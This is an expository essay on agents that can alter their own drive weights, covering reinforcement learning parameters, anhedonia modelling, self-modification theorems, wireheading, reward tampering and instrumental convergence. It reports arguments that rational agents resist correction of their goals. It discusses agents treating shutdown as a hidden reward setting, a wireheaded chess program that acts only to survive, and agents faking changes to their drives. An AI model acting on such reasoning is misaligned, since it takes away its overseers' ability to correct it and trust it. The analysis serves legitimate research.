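# Agents that can tune the intensity of their own drives

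## Drives, their strength, and what changes when it is altered

A drive is a source of motivation that adds its own term to what an agent values. An agent, here, is anything that chooses actions according to what they are worth to it, such as a rat, a person or a piece of software. Hunger and curiosity are drives, and so, in a loose sense, is the reward an engineer gives a program for completing a task. Drives differ in strength, and their strength can change. Usually this happens without the agent deliberately changing it, as when a meal reduces hunger. But some agents can change the strength of a drive themselves. A person can take a drug that dulls appetite, and a program may have access to the number that sets how much its curiosity counts relative to its task.

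The effect of changing a drive's "strength" depends on which quantity the agent changes, because the word can mean several different things. Most of the vocabulary for distinguishing them comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from trial and error. Barto (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that actions in this framework can include secreting a hormone or adjusting a processing parameter, as well as moving. An agent that turns its own curiosity up or down therefore fits the standard formal framework, though the action is unusual.

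### Reward, value and delay

Reward is a number that the agent receives at each step and that scores how things are going. Barto notes that in animals the nervous system produces this number, even when something outside the animal, such as food, triggers it. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the total of its future rewards, so it may have to give up reward now to get more later. The value of an action is the return the agent can expect after taking it.

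Most models give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward by a discount factor, γ, once for each step of delay. The return is then r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, with γ between 0 and 1. A reward ten steps further off keeps about 35% of its weight at γ = 0.9 and about 90% at γ = 0.99. In *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning*, Schweighofer and Doya (2003) interpret γ in terms of survival: an agent with discount factor γ behaves like one that does not discount but has a constant chance of 1−γ of dying at each step. They also explain why an agent should not set γ as close to 1 as it can. An animal has to eat before it starves, long-range predictions are unreliable in a noisy or changing world, and values become harder to learn as γ rises.

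(Real animals and people often discount differently. In many experiments, Doya (2008), in *Modulators of decision making*, reports, they are more sensitive to differences between short delays than between long ones, and a hyperbolic curve, 1/(1 + Kd) for a delay d, fits this better than repeated multiplication by γ. The exponential form is simpler and will do here.)

### Several drives at once

When an agent has more than one drive, the simplest assumption is that their rewards add up, each multiplied by its own drive weight. For an agent with a task and some curiosity:

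total reward = w_T × (task reward) + w_C × (curiosity reward)

Curiosity reward is a kind of intrinsic reward, which the agent generates internally, for instance when it encounters something new. Reward sensitivity multiplies the whole weighted sum, so raising it has the same effect as raising every weight in the same proportion.

Psychologists have disagreed about whether curiosity is a drive like hunger. In the American psychologist Clark Hull's drive theory, as Barto summarises it, primary drives such as hunger and thirst came from bodily deficits, and reducing the deficit rewarded the animal. This did not explain why rhesus monkeys in a 1950 experiment worked for hours at a mechanical puzzle, and learned to unlatch it, with no prospect of food or water. Some theorists responded by adding drives for curiosity, exploration and manipulation. Robert White objected in 1959 that this stretched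 the concept too far, since curiosity does not arise from a bodily need and no final act satisfies it as eating satisfies hunger. The additive formula is compatible with either view because it requires only that each source of motivation contribute a term.

An experiment that Barto describes suggests that it is reasonable to treat hunger as a multiplier. Rats that had trained while hungry ran down an alley to food faster than rats that had trained while fed. When the experimenter fed a group of hungry-trained rats before the test, they slowed down at once, without first having to learn that food was less rewarding on a full stomach. We would expect this if the rats had stored something about the food and their current state multiplied it. The psychologist Dalbir Bindra proposed such a product of an internal state and an incentive. But a need can also change how the value of something varies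 with its amount. In Doya's example, a penny on the pavement doesn't help someone who has lost a wallet and needs the bus fare home. The need creates a threshold in the value of money, which a single weight cannot reproduce.

### From values to choices

An agent could always take the action with the highest value, which Doya calls greedy selection. This is a poor policy while the agent is still learning, since an action may look worse only because the agent has tried it less. A common alternative is softmax choice, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value). Here β is the inverse temperature, so a higher temperature makes choices more random. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β increases the agent becomes more nearly greedy.

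With only two actions, softmax depends on nothing but the difference between their values, multiplied by β. Suppose a task action pays 2 units of task reward and an exploring action pays 1 unit of curiosity reward. Then

P(task) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2w_T − w_C)))

When both weights and β are 1, the difference in value is 1 and the agent chooses the task with probability 0.73. The table shows the results of changing these settings (called meta-parameters in the technical literature) and what a greedy agent would do with the same weights.

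| Change | w_T | w_C | β | P(task) | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | task |
| Double both weights | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.88 | task |
| Double β | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | task |
| Double both weights, halve β | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.73 | task |
| Double the task weight only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | task |
| Double the curiosity weight only | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | tie |
| Triple the curiosity weight only | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.27 | explore |

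Doubling both weights makes the agent favour the task more strongly, even though its curiosity is also twice as strong, because the task's lead over exploring grows from 2 − 1 = 1 to 4 − 2 = 2. Increasing all the weights by the same factor widens the lead of whichever action was already ahead. To change which action is ahead, the agent has to change one weight relative to the other. In this example, exploring wins only when the curiosity weight is more than twice the task weight.

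The discount factor can also change the order while both weights stay the same, but only when the rewards arrive at different times. Suppose the curiosity reward comes immediately and the task reward comes after seven steps. At γ = 0.99, the task is worth 1.86 and P(task) is 0.70. At γ = 0.9, the task is worth 0.96, slightly less than exploring, and P(task) drops to 0.49.

### Why choices do not reveal which setting moved

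The two rows with 0.88 show a serious practical problem. An experimenter who sees only choices cannot tell an agent with strong drives from one with weak drives and low decision noise (high β). Varying the payoffs does not solve this. If the task has payoff x and exploring has payoff y, the choices depend on βw_T·x − βw_C·y, so a long enough experiment can determine the products βw_T and βw_C, and therefore the ratio of the two weights. It cannot separate the overall level of the weights from β, however much data one collects.

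This matters most in research on anhedonia, the loss of interest or pleasure that often accompanies depression. Does an anhedonic person get less out of a reward, or choose more erratically among rewards that are worth as much as ever? Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, re-analysed 392 sessions of a task in which people judged whether a cartoon mouth was long or short. Correct answers for one of the two mouths earned money more often (75% of the time against 30%), so people who responded to reward drifted towards that answer when in doubt. The model behind the analysis updates an expectation Q after each outcome:

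Q ← Q + ε(ρr − Q)

Here r is 1 if the reward came and 0 if it did not, ρ is reward sensitivity, and ε is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the person got and what they expected.

Huys and colleagues wanted to separate reward sensitivity (ρ) from learning rate (ε), which is possible in principle. If a reward comes on 75% of trials, Q settles around 0.75ρ whatever the learning rate, so ρ determines where Q settles and ε how quickly it gets there. In practice the two overlap, and their estimates had a correlation of −0.41 across sessions. Higher scores on a questionnaire measure of anhedonic depression went with lower ρ and showed no reliable link to ε. But doubling both ρ and the starting value of Q doubles every later Q, which has exactly the same effect on choices as doubling β. The model therefore had no separate β, and Huys and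 colleagues acknowledge that β "can substitute *exactly* for *ρ*", so apparent insensitivity to reward could be excess exploration.

Later papers have interpreted the same result as lower reward sensitivity or as higher temperature, meaning more variable choice. Robinson and Chase (2017), in *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders*, describe the re-analysis as having found increased temperature in anhedonia. Sahni, Frey and McCabe (2025), in *Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning*, cite it in one place for lower reward sensitivity and in another for more variable choice. In their own experiment, 155 young people learned which shapes led to pictures of puppies and which to less button-pressing. The best-fitting model had a temperature parameter but no sensitivity parameter. In that model, anhedonia correlated with higher temperature, but the correlations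 (about 0.16 in size) did not survive correction for multiple tests. Both interpretations are consistent with the arithmetic because they describe the same product, reward sensitivity multiplied by inverse temperature.

Other papers also blur the distinction between inverse temperature (β) and reward sensitivity (ρ). *Modeling flexible behavior in childhood to adulthood shows age-dependent learning mechanisms* calls β "value sensitivity". *Neurocomputational training to boost reward learning and sensitivity in anhedonic individuals* reports a trial in which the parameter that changed was the inverse temperature, which rose by an average of 1.13 with the real training and 0.23 with the sham. Behaviour did change, but the trial's choice data cannot show that rewards came to matter more to the participants. *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* makes the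 distinction explicit by fitting two separate families of models, one with β and one with ρ.

Prediction errors may help distinguish reward sensitivity (ρ) from inverse temperature (β) when choices cannot. Reward sensitivity enters prediction errors directly, through the term ρr. *Interpretation of individual differences in computational neuroscience using a latent input approach* explains that inverse temperature weights differences in value at the moment of choice and does not affect prediction errors. A brain signal that tracks prediction errors should therefore grow with ρ but not with β. However, one person's brain could produce more signal per unit of error than another's, so a stronger signal would not necessarily mean a higher ρ.

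High randomness in an agent's choices also hides the effects of its other settings. Robinson and Chase simulated 10,000 agents with different temperatures and attitudes to risk, each choosing between a sure $0.50 and an even chance of $1. At low temperature, attitude to risk clearly affected the agents' choices. At high temperature, they took the gamble about half the time whatever their attitude. Similarly, an agent with a high temperature (β close to 0) could double its curiosity weight with almost no visible effect on its choices.

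### Multiplying rewards by a constant

Economists and decision theorists usually treat the scale of utility as arbitrary, and for a perfect maximiser it is. Such an agent calculates the expected utility of each action, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability, and takes the action with the largest sum. Multiplying every utility by the same positive constant k multiplies every sum by k, so the same action still has the largest sum. The agent could therefore double its reward sensitivity repeatedly without changing its behaviour.

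Multiplying all the weights by k does change how a softmax agent chooses, because it has the same effect as multiplying β by k. It also changes how the agent behaves while learning. Suppose the agent in the example starts with no idea what either action is worth and learns by the rule above with a learning rate of 0.1. After ten tries of each action, its estimates have covered 65% of the distance to the true values, whatever the scale. But the gap between the two estimates is 0.65 with the original weights and 1.30 with doubled weights, so P(task) is 0.66 with the original weights and 0.79 with doubled ones. With doubled weights, P(task) takes only seven tries of each action to pass 0.73, the limit it approaches with the original weights.

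Other learning rules respond more directly. A policy-gradient rule skips the estimates and adjusts the tendency to take an action by an amount proportional to the reward that followed, so that doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. That may be welcome or not. Small learning rates make learning slow, Schweighofer and Doya observe, and large ones make it oscillate. (A rule that first divides rewards by their typical size cancels the factor k again, which is one reason engineers use such rules.)

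### Adding a constant to rewards

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change behavior in the two-action example, even for an agent that chooses by softmax, because the constant cancels out of the difference between the rewards. It also has no effect over a longer stretch if the number of steps is fixed, since the agent then receives the constant the same number of times whatever it does.

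Adding a constant to every reward can change which action is best if the agent can end the episode. Suppose it has a third action, stopping, after which it receives no more reward. With both weights at 1 and γ = 0.9, doing the task forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, exploring forever is worth 10, and stopping is worth 0. If 3 is subtracted from every reward, the task pays −1 per step and is worth −10 in total, while exploring is worth −20. Stopping is still worth 0 because no rewards follow it, so it changes from the worst option to the best. A positive constant can instead make the agent prefer to keep going. An agent that earns 5 for finishing a job and nothing for waiting should finish, but if 1 is added to each reward, finishing is worth 6 and waiting forever is worth 10.

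Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works and maximises expected reward. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions, and show that, for this agent, dying is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0. If rewards are bounded and never negative, and some available action has a nonzero value, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative and a fatal action is available, the agent takes it. Shifting the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

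No real system could run the agent in these theorems, and Martin and colleagues warn that practical agents may behave differently. But the mechanism is simple enough to carry over, because it needs only an ending whose value stays at 0 while all other rewards shift. The remedy, also simple, is to model the ending as a state with its own reward and shift that reward with the rest. Without this, the zero point of the reward scale acts as a hidden setting for self-preservation, which an agent can change if it can make everything feel a little better or worse to itself.

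### Three ways to judge a change

Whether a change in a drive's strength is an improvement depends on who judges it. Suppose the agent in the example can raise its curiosity weight from 1 to 2.

One can judge the change by the drives the agent has beforehand (the current standard) or by those it would have afterwards (the new standard). The current standard counts a task action as worth 2 and an exploring action as worth 1, even in the future where the weight on exploring has gone up. Under the new standard, each action is worth 2 in both futures. Whichever standard is used, the same weights must apply to both futures. Adding up the unchanged future with the old weights and the changed future with the new ones would compare sums in different units, and the future with bigger weights would tend to score higher for that reason alone.

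The two standards sometimes agree. Changing β alters what the agent does but not how much it values any reward, so the standards are identical for that change. If the agent doubles both weights, the totals double but every comparison between futures stays the same, provided that the doubling covers all its drives. Changing only one weight, or the discount factor, can make the standards disagree, and whether the agent goes ahead with the change can then depend on which standard it uses.

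An outer objective is a measure of success that the agent's settings cannot alter. In the example, it might be the number of tasks completed, however much the agent values curiosity. For an animal, it might be the number of surviving offspring. Barto describes simulations in which researchers searched through many possible reward functions, let agents learn from each, and scored the resulting behaviour with a separate "evolutionary fitness function". The search used this score to compare reward functions, but the agents never received it as a reward.

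## Whether a rational agent would alter its own drives

An agent deciding whether to raise its curiosity weight has to decide with the drives it already has. This is the basis of the preservation argument, which holds that a rational agent will normally leave its drives alone. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in 2008 about any sufficiently intelligent system. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates it with a machine that wants only to make paperclips and is considering wanting to make thumbtacks instead. Because the machine still wants paperclips, it judges each goal by how many paperclips would result, and keeping its current goal would probably result in more.

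Jürgen Schmidhuber reached the same view by considering the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Its utility function is the rule, including drive weights, that scores each possible course of events. The machine could rewrite this function only after proving the rewrite "useful according to the present utility function", so in both arguments, a change is judged by the agent's current utility function.

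### Hibbard's proposition

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned the argument into a proof. In Hibbard's model an agent follows a policy, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and returns an action. The policy also returns the policy that the agent will follow at the next step, so it can replace itself. The value of a policy π after a history h is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ × (expected value of the successor policy at the next step)

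Proposition 4 states that the best such policy, π*, always names itself as its successor. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some point switching to another policy, π′, were strictly better than keeping π*. Then π′ would do better than π* after some possible next observation. But π* picks the best available combination of action and successor at every point, so no policy can do better from there.

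The proof assumes that the discount factor γ is constant, that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent switches only for a strict improvement. Hibbard's reason for the last assumption is that self-modification isn't worth the trouble if it brings no gain. He applies the result to changes in the discount factor as well as in the utility function, but not to changes in beliefs. An agent that looked ahead to judge a new way of predicting would be relying on its old predictions, so it has to test the new way against what has already happened.

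In the formula, u stays the same whichever successor the agent picks. Hibbard's model therefore assumes that the agent judges every successor by its current utility function. The proposition describes what such an agent will do, but it doesn't show that an agent must judge successors this way.

### Three kinds of self-modifying agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compared agents that use different standards. In their model each action has two parts, an ordinary action in the world and a choice of the utility function that the agent will have at the next step:

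a_t = (world action, u_{t+1})

Choosing u_{t+1} = u_t means leaving oneself alone. Utilities lie between 0 and 1 at each step, γ is constant, and the agent can make any change at any time. This exaggerates what real agents can do, deliberately: an agent that declines to modify itself when every modification is available will also decline when few are. (A parallel version lets the agent pick its next policy directly.)

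Everitt and colleagues define three ways of valuing the future. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores every step with its current utility function and predicts that it will keep following its current policy even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also scores every step with its current utility function, but correctly predicts that modifying itself will change how it acts.

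We can apply these to the two-action agent from the previous section, which chooses by softmax between doing a task, worth 2, and exploring, worth 1. With both weights and β at 1, it does the task 73% of the time and earns an average of 1.73 per step. Suppose it can raise its curiosity weight to 10, which would make it explore more than 99.9% of the time, or raise β to 2, which would make it do the task 88% of the time. The last three columns give the average score per step each kind of agent would expect.

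| Agent | Utility function it scores with | Behaviour it predicts | No change | w_C = 10 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have then | its altered self's | 1.73 | 10.0 | 1.88 |
| Ignorant | today's | its present self's | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Realistic | today's | its altered self's | 1.73 | 1.00 | 1.88 |

The realistic agent rejects the extra curiosity and accepts the higher β. Extra curiosity would make it spend nearly all its time on something it currently values at 1, when it could get 2 most of the time. The higher β would make it pick the task more often.

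The hedonistic agent compares 10.0 with 1.73, which mixes the two standards. By the new standard alone, the unchanged future is worth 4.15, so raising the weight to 10 still looks good. But if the weight goes up only to 2, the two futures are worth the same by the new standard, while the hedonistic agent compares 2.0 with 1.73 and makes the change. It can always improve its score by inflating a weight, even when the change is no improvement by any standard applied consistently.

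### What the theorems prove

Hedonistic agents provably do best by adopting a utility function that gives everything the maximum score of 1. Whatever the agent then does in the world, it collects 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and no sequence of scores between 0 and 1 can have a larger discounted total. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that is rewarded for winning and finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with "return 1". After that, it has no reason to play good chess. At worst, it acts only to survive and keep collecting its score, and could be hard to stop. It might instead be indifferent to being shut down.

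Ignorant agents are indifferent to self-modification. If two plans are identical except that one includes a change to the agent itself, the agent predicts the same future actions under both and scores them with the same function, so it gives them the same value. It might then choose the plan with the change and damage itself by accident. The proof relies on "modification-independence", the assumption that neither the agent's beliefs about the world nor its utilities depend directly on which modifications it has made.

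Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor policy that would act badly after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, adopting that successor would lower its expected score. It would score higher by taking the same action in the world and keeping its original policy, so an optimal agent would do that instead. Each successor it adopts is therefore as good as the last.

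This theorem is stronger than Hibbard's result in one respect. Hibbard had to assume that the agent doesn't change itself when there is a tie, and the proposition then holds even for ignorant agents. The later theorem lets the agent break ties in any way. The agent might rewrite itself to run faster, for instance, but it won't make a change that lowers its utility, as measured by its original utility function. A supporting theorem shows that there is always an optimal policy that never modifies itself, because an ordinary policy can produce the same sequence of world actions as any self-modifying policy.

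That last step requires that the agent can already carry out the best policy. The softmax agent in the table cannot, because its choices are noisy, so raising β can bring it a real gain. The theorem also covers only situations the agent's own choices can lead to. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it is "nearly tautological" for realistic agents to do well by their original utility function, since that is what the realistic value function measures. I think the other two results are more informative, because they show how an agent goes wrong if it lacks either the current standard or an accurate forecast of its own behaviour.

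### Wireheading

Everitt and colleagues distinguish hedonistic self-modification from wireheading, in which the agent keeps its utility function but corrupts the reward or evidence that feeds into it. The chess program would be wireheading if it tampered with the chessboard software so that it received the reward for a win after every move. Their theorem about realistic agents does not rule out wireheading. If the agent's current utility function scores the reward received, a faked reward counts as much as a real one.

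Hibbard describes a formal version of the problem, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's "delusion box", which lets an agent replace its observations with any others it chooses. An agent that values received reward can use the box to get the maximum reward of 1 at every step, and on average gets less without it. The agent therefore uses the box once it is confident enough that the box exists.

Hibbard proposes defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead of over its observations. In one of his examples, the agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its previous action matches the state of a switch, which may flip at random on every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. An agent that watches the switch can be right on three steps out of four and guess on the other, for an average of 0.875. Turning on the delusion box would stop it from following the real switch and lower its average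 to 0.5, so it leaves the box off. Hibbard shows this only for two small examples, and notes that in a fully predictable world the agent would have no continuing need to observe.

The distinction matters for any agent that can adjust a drive weight, because the weight could fall on either side of it. Suppose one part of a program multiplies curiosity by w_C and passes the total to another part that plans. If the planner values tasks and discoveries in their present proportions, it will not raise w_C to 10. If it values the total it receives, it will raise w_C without any change in what it values. Miller and colleagues interpret wireheading in this way. On their view, if a machine seems to want some outcome but tampers with its internal measure of progress, observers were wrong about its goal, which was a high reading all along.

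### Agents whose reward function changes

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna, 2019) extends the standard of judging changes by current goals to reinforcement learning. It calls the principle "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function. At each step, the agent scores possible futures with the reward function it has at that moment. It should therefore have little incentive to switch to another reward function just because that one would give more reward.

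But if the reward function does change, the agent's plans change with it. On Monday, an agent with a curiosity weight of 1 may plan a week of work on its task. If the weight rises to 10 overnight, the agent may drop the plan on Tuesday. This is time-inconsistency, because the agent's later choices depart from its earlier plan even though it has learned nothing new about the world.

Agents can deal with time-inconsistency in two ways. A "TI-considering" agent takes it into account when planning, as Omohundro's argument requires. In the two-action example, it expects a reward of 1.00 per step if its curiosity weight rises to 10 and 1.73 if it doesn't, so it would give up as much as 0.73 per step to prevent the change. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if its future actions will optimize its current reward function, so it expects 1.73 either way and would give up nothing to prevent the change.

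Which of these is preferable depends on whether the agent's present drives are right. If designers have given an agent the wrong utility function, they will want to correct it, but Everitt and colleagues (2016) point out that a realistic agent will resist. Such an agent may also try to stop a learning process meant to refine its goals, or even switch off its own exploration, since trying apparently inferior actions lowers expected utility by its present beliefs. An agent that ignores time-inconsistency has no such motive to resist correction, but it also has no motive to avoid an accidental change that makes it useless.

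### When a change pays by the current standard

A realistic agent will sometimes change its drives, because the change itself can have useful effects. Omohundro gave three cases: the agent might care directly about the form of its utility function, storing the function might take a lot of resources, or other agents might respond to what they can see of it.

Miller and colleagues develop the last case. In one of their games, Alice can be nice or mean to an agent, and the agent promises to reward her if she is nice. Suppose the agent gains 5 if she is nice and loses 1 if it rewards her. Once she has been nice, the agent does better by withholding the reward. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the agent gets 0. Now suppose that the agent first gives itself a drive to keep promises, worth 2 each time it keeps one, and that Alice can see this. The agent will now reward her, because the 2 it gains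 from keeping its promise exceeds the 1 it loses, so Alice is nice. Measured by its original drives, the agent gets 5 − 1 = 4 instead of 0.

The same reasoning can favour less agreeable drives. An agent dividing $100 with someone else might make itself hate receiving less than $80, since the other party would then probably accept $20, but if both do this, they get nothing. A drive towards honesty can also be a disadvantage. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid only the fields if they can't tell which it is. If everyone knows that the agent cannot lie, it will announce that a strong castle is strong, so attackers will infer from its silence that a castle is weak. The agent may do better if everyone knows it can lie, because attackers will then always raid only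 the fields.

All these gains depend on other agents being able to observe the drive at least partly, and on their behaviour mattering to the agent that has it. An agent far more powerful than everything around it would therefore have little reason to change its drives for these gains. An agent would do even better by appearing to change without changing, so others have reason to look for evidence that is hard to fake.

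An agent that discounts inconsistently over time has a reason to change itself even when no other agents are present. Hibbard's proof excludes this case by requiring a constant γ. Suppose an agent discounts hyperbolically, dividing each reward by 1 + d for a delay of d days, and will have to choose between 1 unit on day 10 and 2 units on day 12. Today these are worth 0.09 and 0.15, so it wants to wait for the larger reward. On day 10 they will be worth 1 and 0.67, and it will take the smaller one. If it switched to exponential discounting with γ = 0.9 before then, the larger reward would be worth 1.62 on day 10 and it would wait. The switch is therefore an improvement by the agent's current standard. However, if it also faces the same kind of choice today, it would rather switch after making that choice, since it now prefers 1 unit today to 2 units in two days.

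### The timing objection

The preservation argument is part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has defended. On this view, agents with very different final goals will tend to seek some of the same means, such as survival, resources and the preservation of their goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis is supposed to hold whatever an agent's ends are, so it can appeal only to means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

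Suppose a woman wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but will lose the wish overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all through the first day without pressing the button, wakes up the next day no longer wanting a blue wall, and does no more painting. According to the objection, she never fails to pursue a goal while she has it.

The obvious reply is that she makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she keeps wanting it, so pressing the button is a necessary means to her end. It is irrational to pass up that means, whether or not she still cares when the wall stays half-painted. Defenders of the objection answer that a goal is a special kind of means, because giving it up can never cause an agent to fail at a goal that it has at the time of the failure.

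Critics have also questioned whether this leaves enough of the idea of a goal. If someone wants a blue wall, we normally expect the wish to steer her away from choices that she knows will prevent it, including giving up the wish. The critics count an unpainted wall as a failure because she now wants it painted, while under the objection an outcome is a failure only if it conflicts with the goals she has when it occurs.

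This is weaker than the hedonistic agent's rule, which gives it a positive reason to adopt easy goals. Southan and colleagues claim only that it would not be irrational for agents to abandon their goals. They do not predict that agents will do so, and their claim is compatible with goal preservation often being useful. Their objection does show that the preservation argument needs more than "take the means to your ends". It must also assume that an agent's present goals apply to times when the agent may no longer have them. The replies show that the argument works when goals do apply to those times, as a realistic agent's goals do by definition.

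An agent's reason to protect its drives also depends on how far ahead it looks. If the two-action agent's curiosity weight will rise to 10 from the next step onwards, the agent will lose 0.73 on each step from then on, judged by its current standard. The discounted total loss is 6.6 at γ = 0.9, 0.73 at γ = 0.5, and zero at γ = 0. An agent that cares only about the present step therefore has no reason to protect its drives, even if it uses its current standard.

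### How often an agent would keep its desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow instead asks how likely we should think an agent is to keep its desires if we know nothing about what it wants. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that the agent's desires are drawn at random. An earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, spells out what this means. We expect every possible outcome to satisfy the agent equally well, we think each outcome is as likely to exceed that expectation by a given amount as to fall short by the same amount, and learning how much the agent likes one outcome tells us nothing about how much it likes the others. In a single choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either.

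Choices in sequence are different. Suppose the agent can either keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will lead it to choose a. If it cares only about which of the two it gets, keeping its desires is never worse. Half the time it prefers b and wants to keep its desires. Otherwise it is indifferent to the change, because it prefers a and would get it either way.

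Gallow also allows that the agent may care about the change itself, so that getting the same thing with its old desires and with its new ones counts as two different outcomes. Keeping its desires then gives the agent the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives it a third outcome. Gallow concludes that the agent is more than 50% likely to keep its desires. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, and the probability is two thirds. If the agent had nine options to choose from after keeping its desires, the probability would be 90%.

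The remaining probability belongs to agents that would rather have a future with changed desires than anything they could get by staying the same. Gallow also describes an agent that can get what it wants only by letting its desires change. It wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing that button makes it want to press the right one, and pressing the right one makes it want to press the left one again. If it refuses to let its desires change, it can never press the left button.

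Gallow's result supports Omohundro and Bostrom to a limited extent. It shows a bias towards keeping desires in one simple kind of decision, and Gallow expects the same mechanism to apply in many others. But Gallow doesn't estimate how likely an agent is to face each kind of decision, and so cannot say how often keeping its desires would be the rational choice overall. Gallow also evaluates both futures by the agent's present desires, which leaves the timing objection unanswered.

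The bias also depends on the agent's ability to choose well later. Keeping its desires is valuable because the agent will then pick whichever of a and b it likes better. If its later choices were completely random (β = 0), it would get an average of the two, and would be no more likely to keep its desires than to change them.

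## Why limited agents can gain from altered rewards

The theorem that a realistic agent gains nothing by modifying itself assumes that the agent can already carry out the best policy. Most agents can't, because their choices are noisy, they plan only a few steps ahead, or their lives end before they have finished learning. Such an agent can sometimes satisfy its current drives better by acting on different ones.

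The two-action agent again chooses between a task worth 2 and exploring, worth 1. With both weights and β at 1, it does the task 73% of the time and averages 1.73 per step. If it doubles its task weight, it does the task 95% of the time and averages 1.95 by its original standard, which still values the task at 2. The score rises because exaggerating the drive compensates for some of the noise in the agent's choices.

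How much the agent gains depends on how noisy its choices are. At β = 0 it chooses at random whatever its weights are, so doubling the task weight has no effect. At β = 5 it already does the task more than 99% of the time, so the gain is less than 0.01. At β = 1 the gain is 0.22, which is close to the maximum from doubling the weight at any β.

Exaggerating a drive also hurts the agent when that drive is the wrong one to follow. Suppose that on one occasion in five, exploring would score 3 instead of 1. The table gives the average score per step by the original standard.

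| Agent | Original weights | Task weight doubled | Both weights doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy (β = 1) | 1.93 | 2.02 | 2.08 |
| Greedy | 2.20 | 2.00 | 2.20 |

Doubling the task weight still helps the noisy agent, but it harms the greedy one, which now passes up every good discovery. The same change can therefore help one agent and harm another, even if they have identical values.

The noisy agent does even better by doubling both weights, but doubling them helps only with noise. If an agent chooses precisely but plans too few steps ahead, or cannot see something it needs to know, only a different mix of drives can help.

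### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turned the choice of drives into a search problem. They fix an agent, with all its limitations, and a set of environments that it might be born into. They also fix a fitness function F that scores a whole life, for instance by the amount of food eaten. For each candidate reward function r, the agent lives many lives in which it learns from r alone. The optimal reward function is then

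r* = the r that gives the highest average F(life of the agent that learns from r)

F is an outer objective, the "evolutionary fitness function" in the simulations that Barto describes. One candidate reward function rewards the agent whenever its fitness goes up. The optimal reward function can't do worse than that one, so the open question is whether another candidate does better.

In the first experiment, the agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with boxes in two corners. A closed box contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats it during the single step when the box is half-open. Fitness is the number of meals. In one version, there is no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on whether each box was open, half-open or closed.

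The best reward function found for this version gave 0.5 or 0.3 for having just eaten, −0.05 for most hungry steps, and −0.01 for a hungry step with a box half-open. The smaller penalty made opening a box slightly attractive in itself, so the agent kept opening boxes during the 10,000 steps when it gained nothing by doing so, and learned the way between them. When the food appeared, the agent could start eating at once. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't take the time to eat.

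Even the best reward function that depended only on eating gave a small negative reward for every hungry step, as well as a reward for eating. The penalty doesn't change which policy is best, but it changes how the agent learns. The agent's initial estimates are close to 0 for every action, so any action it tries soon looks worse than those it hasn't tried, and this makes its exploration more efficient.

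### Different limits call for different drives

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* explains such results as compensation for the agent's limitations. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this explanation by varying the limitation. Their agent lives on a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The designer wants the agent to eat as many worms as possible.

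The agent has two possible drives, one for eating and one for novelty. The novelty reward is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The reward is 0 if the agent took that action there on the previous step, and 0.9 if it last did so ten steps ago.

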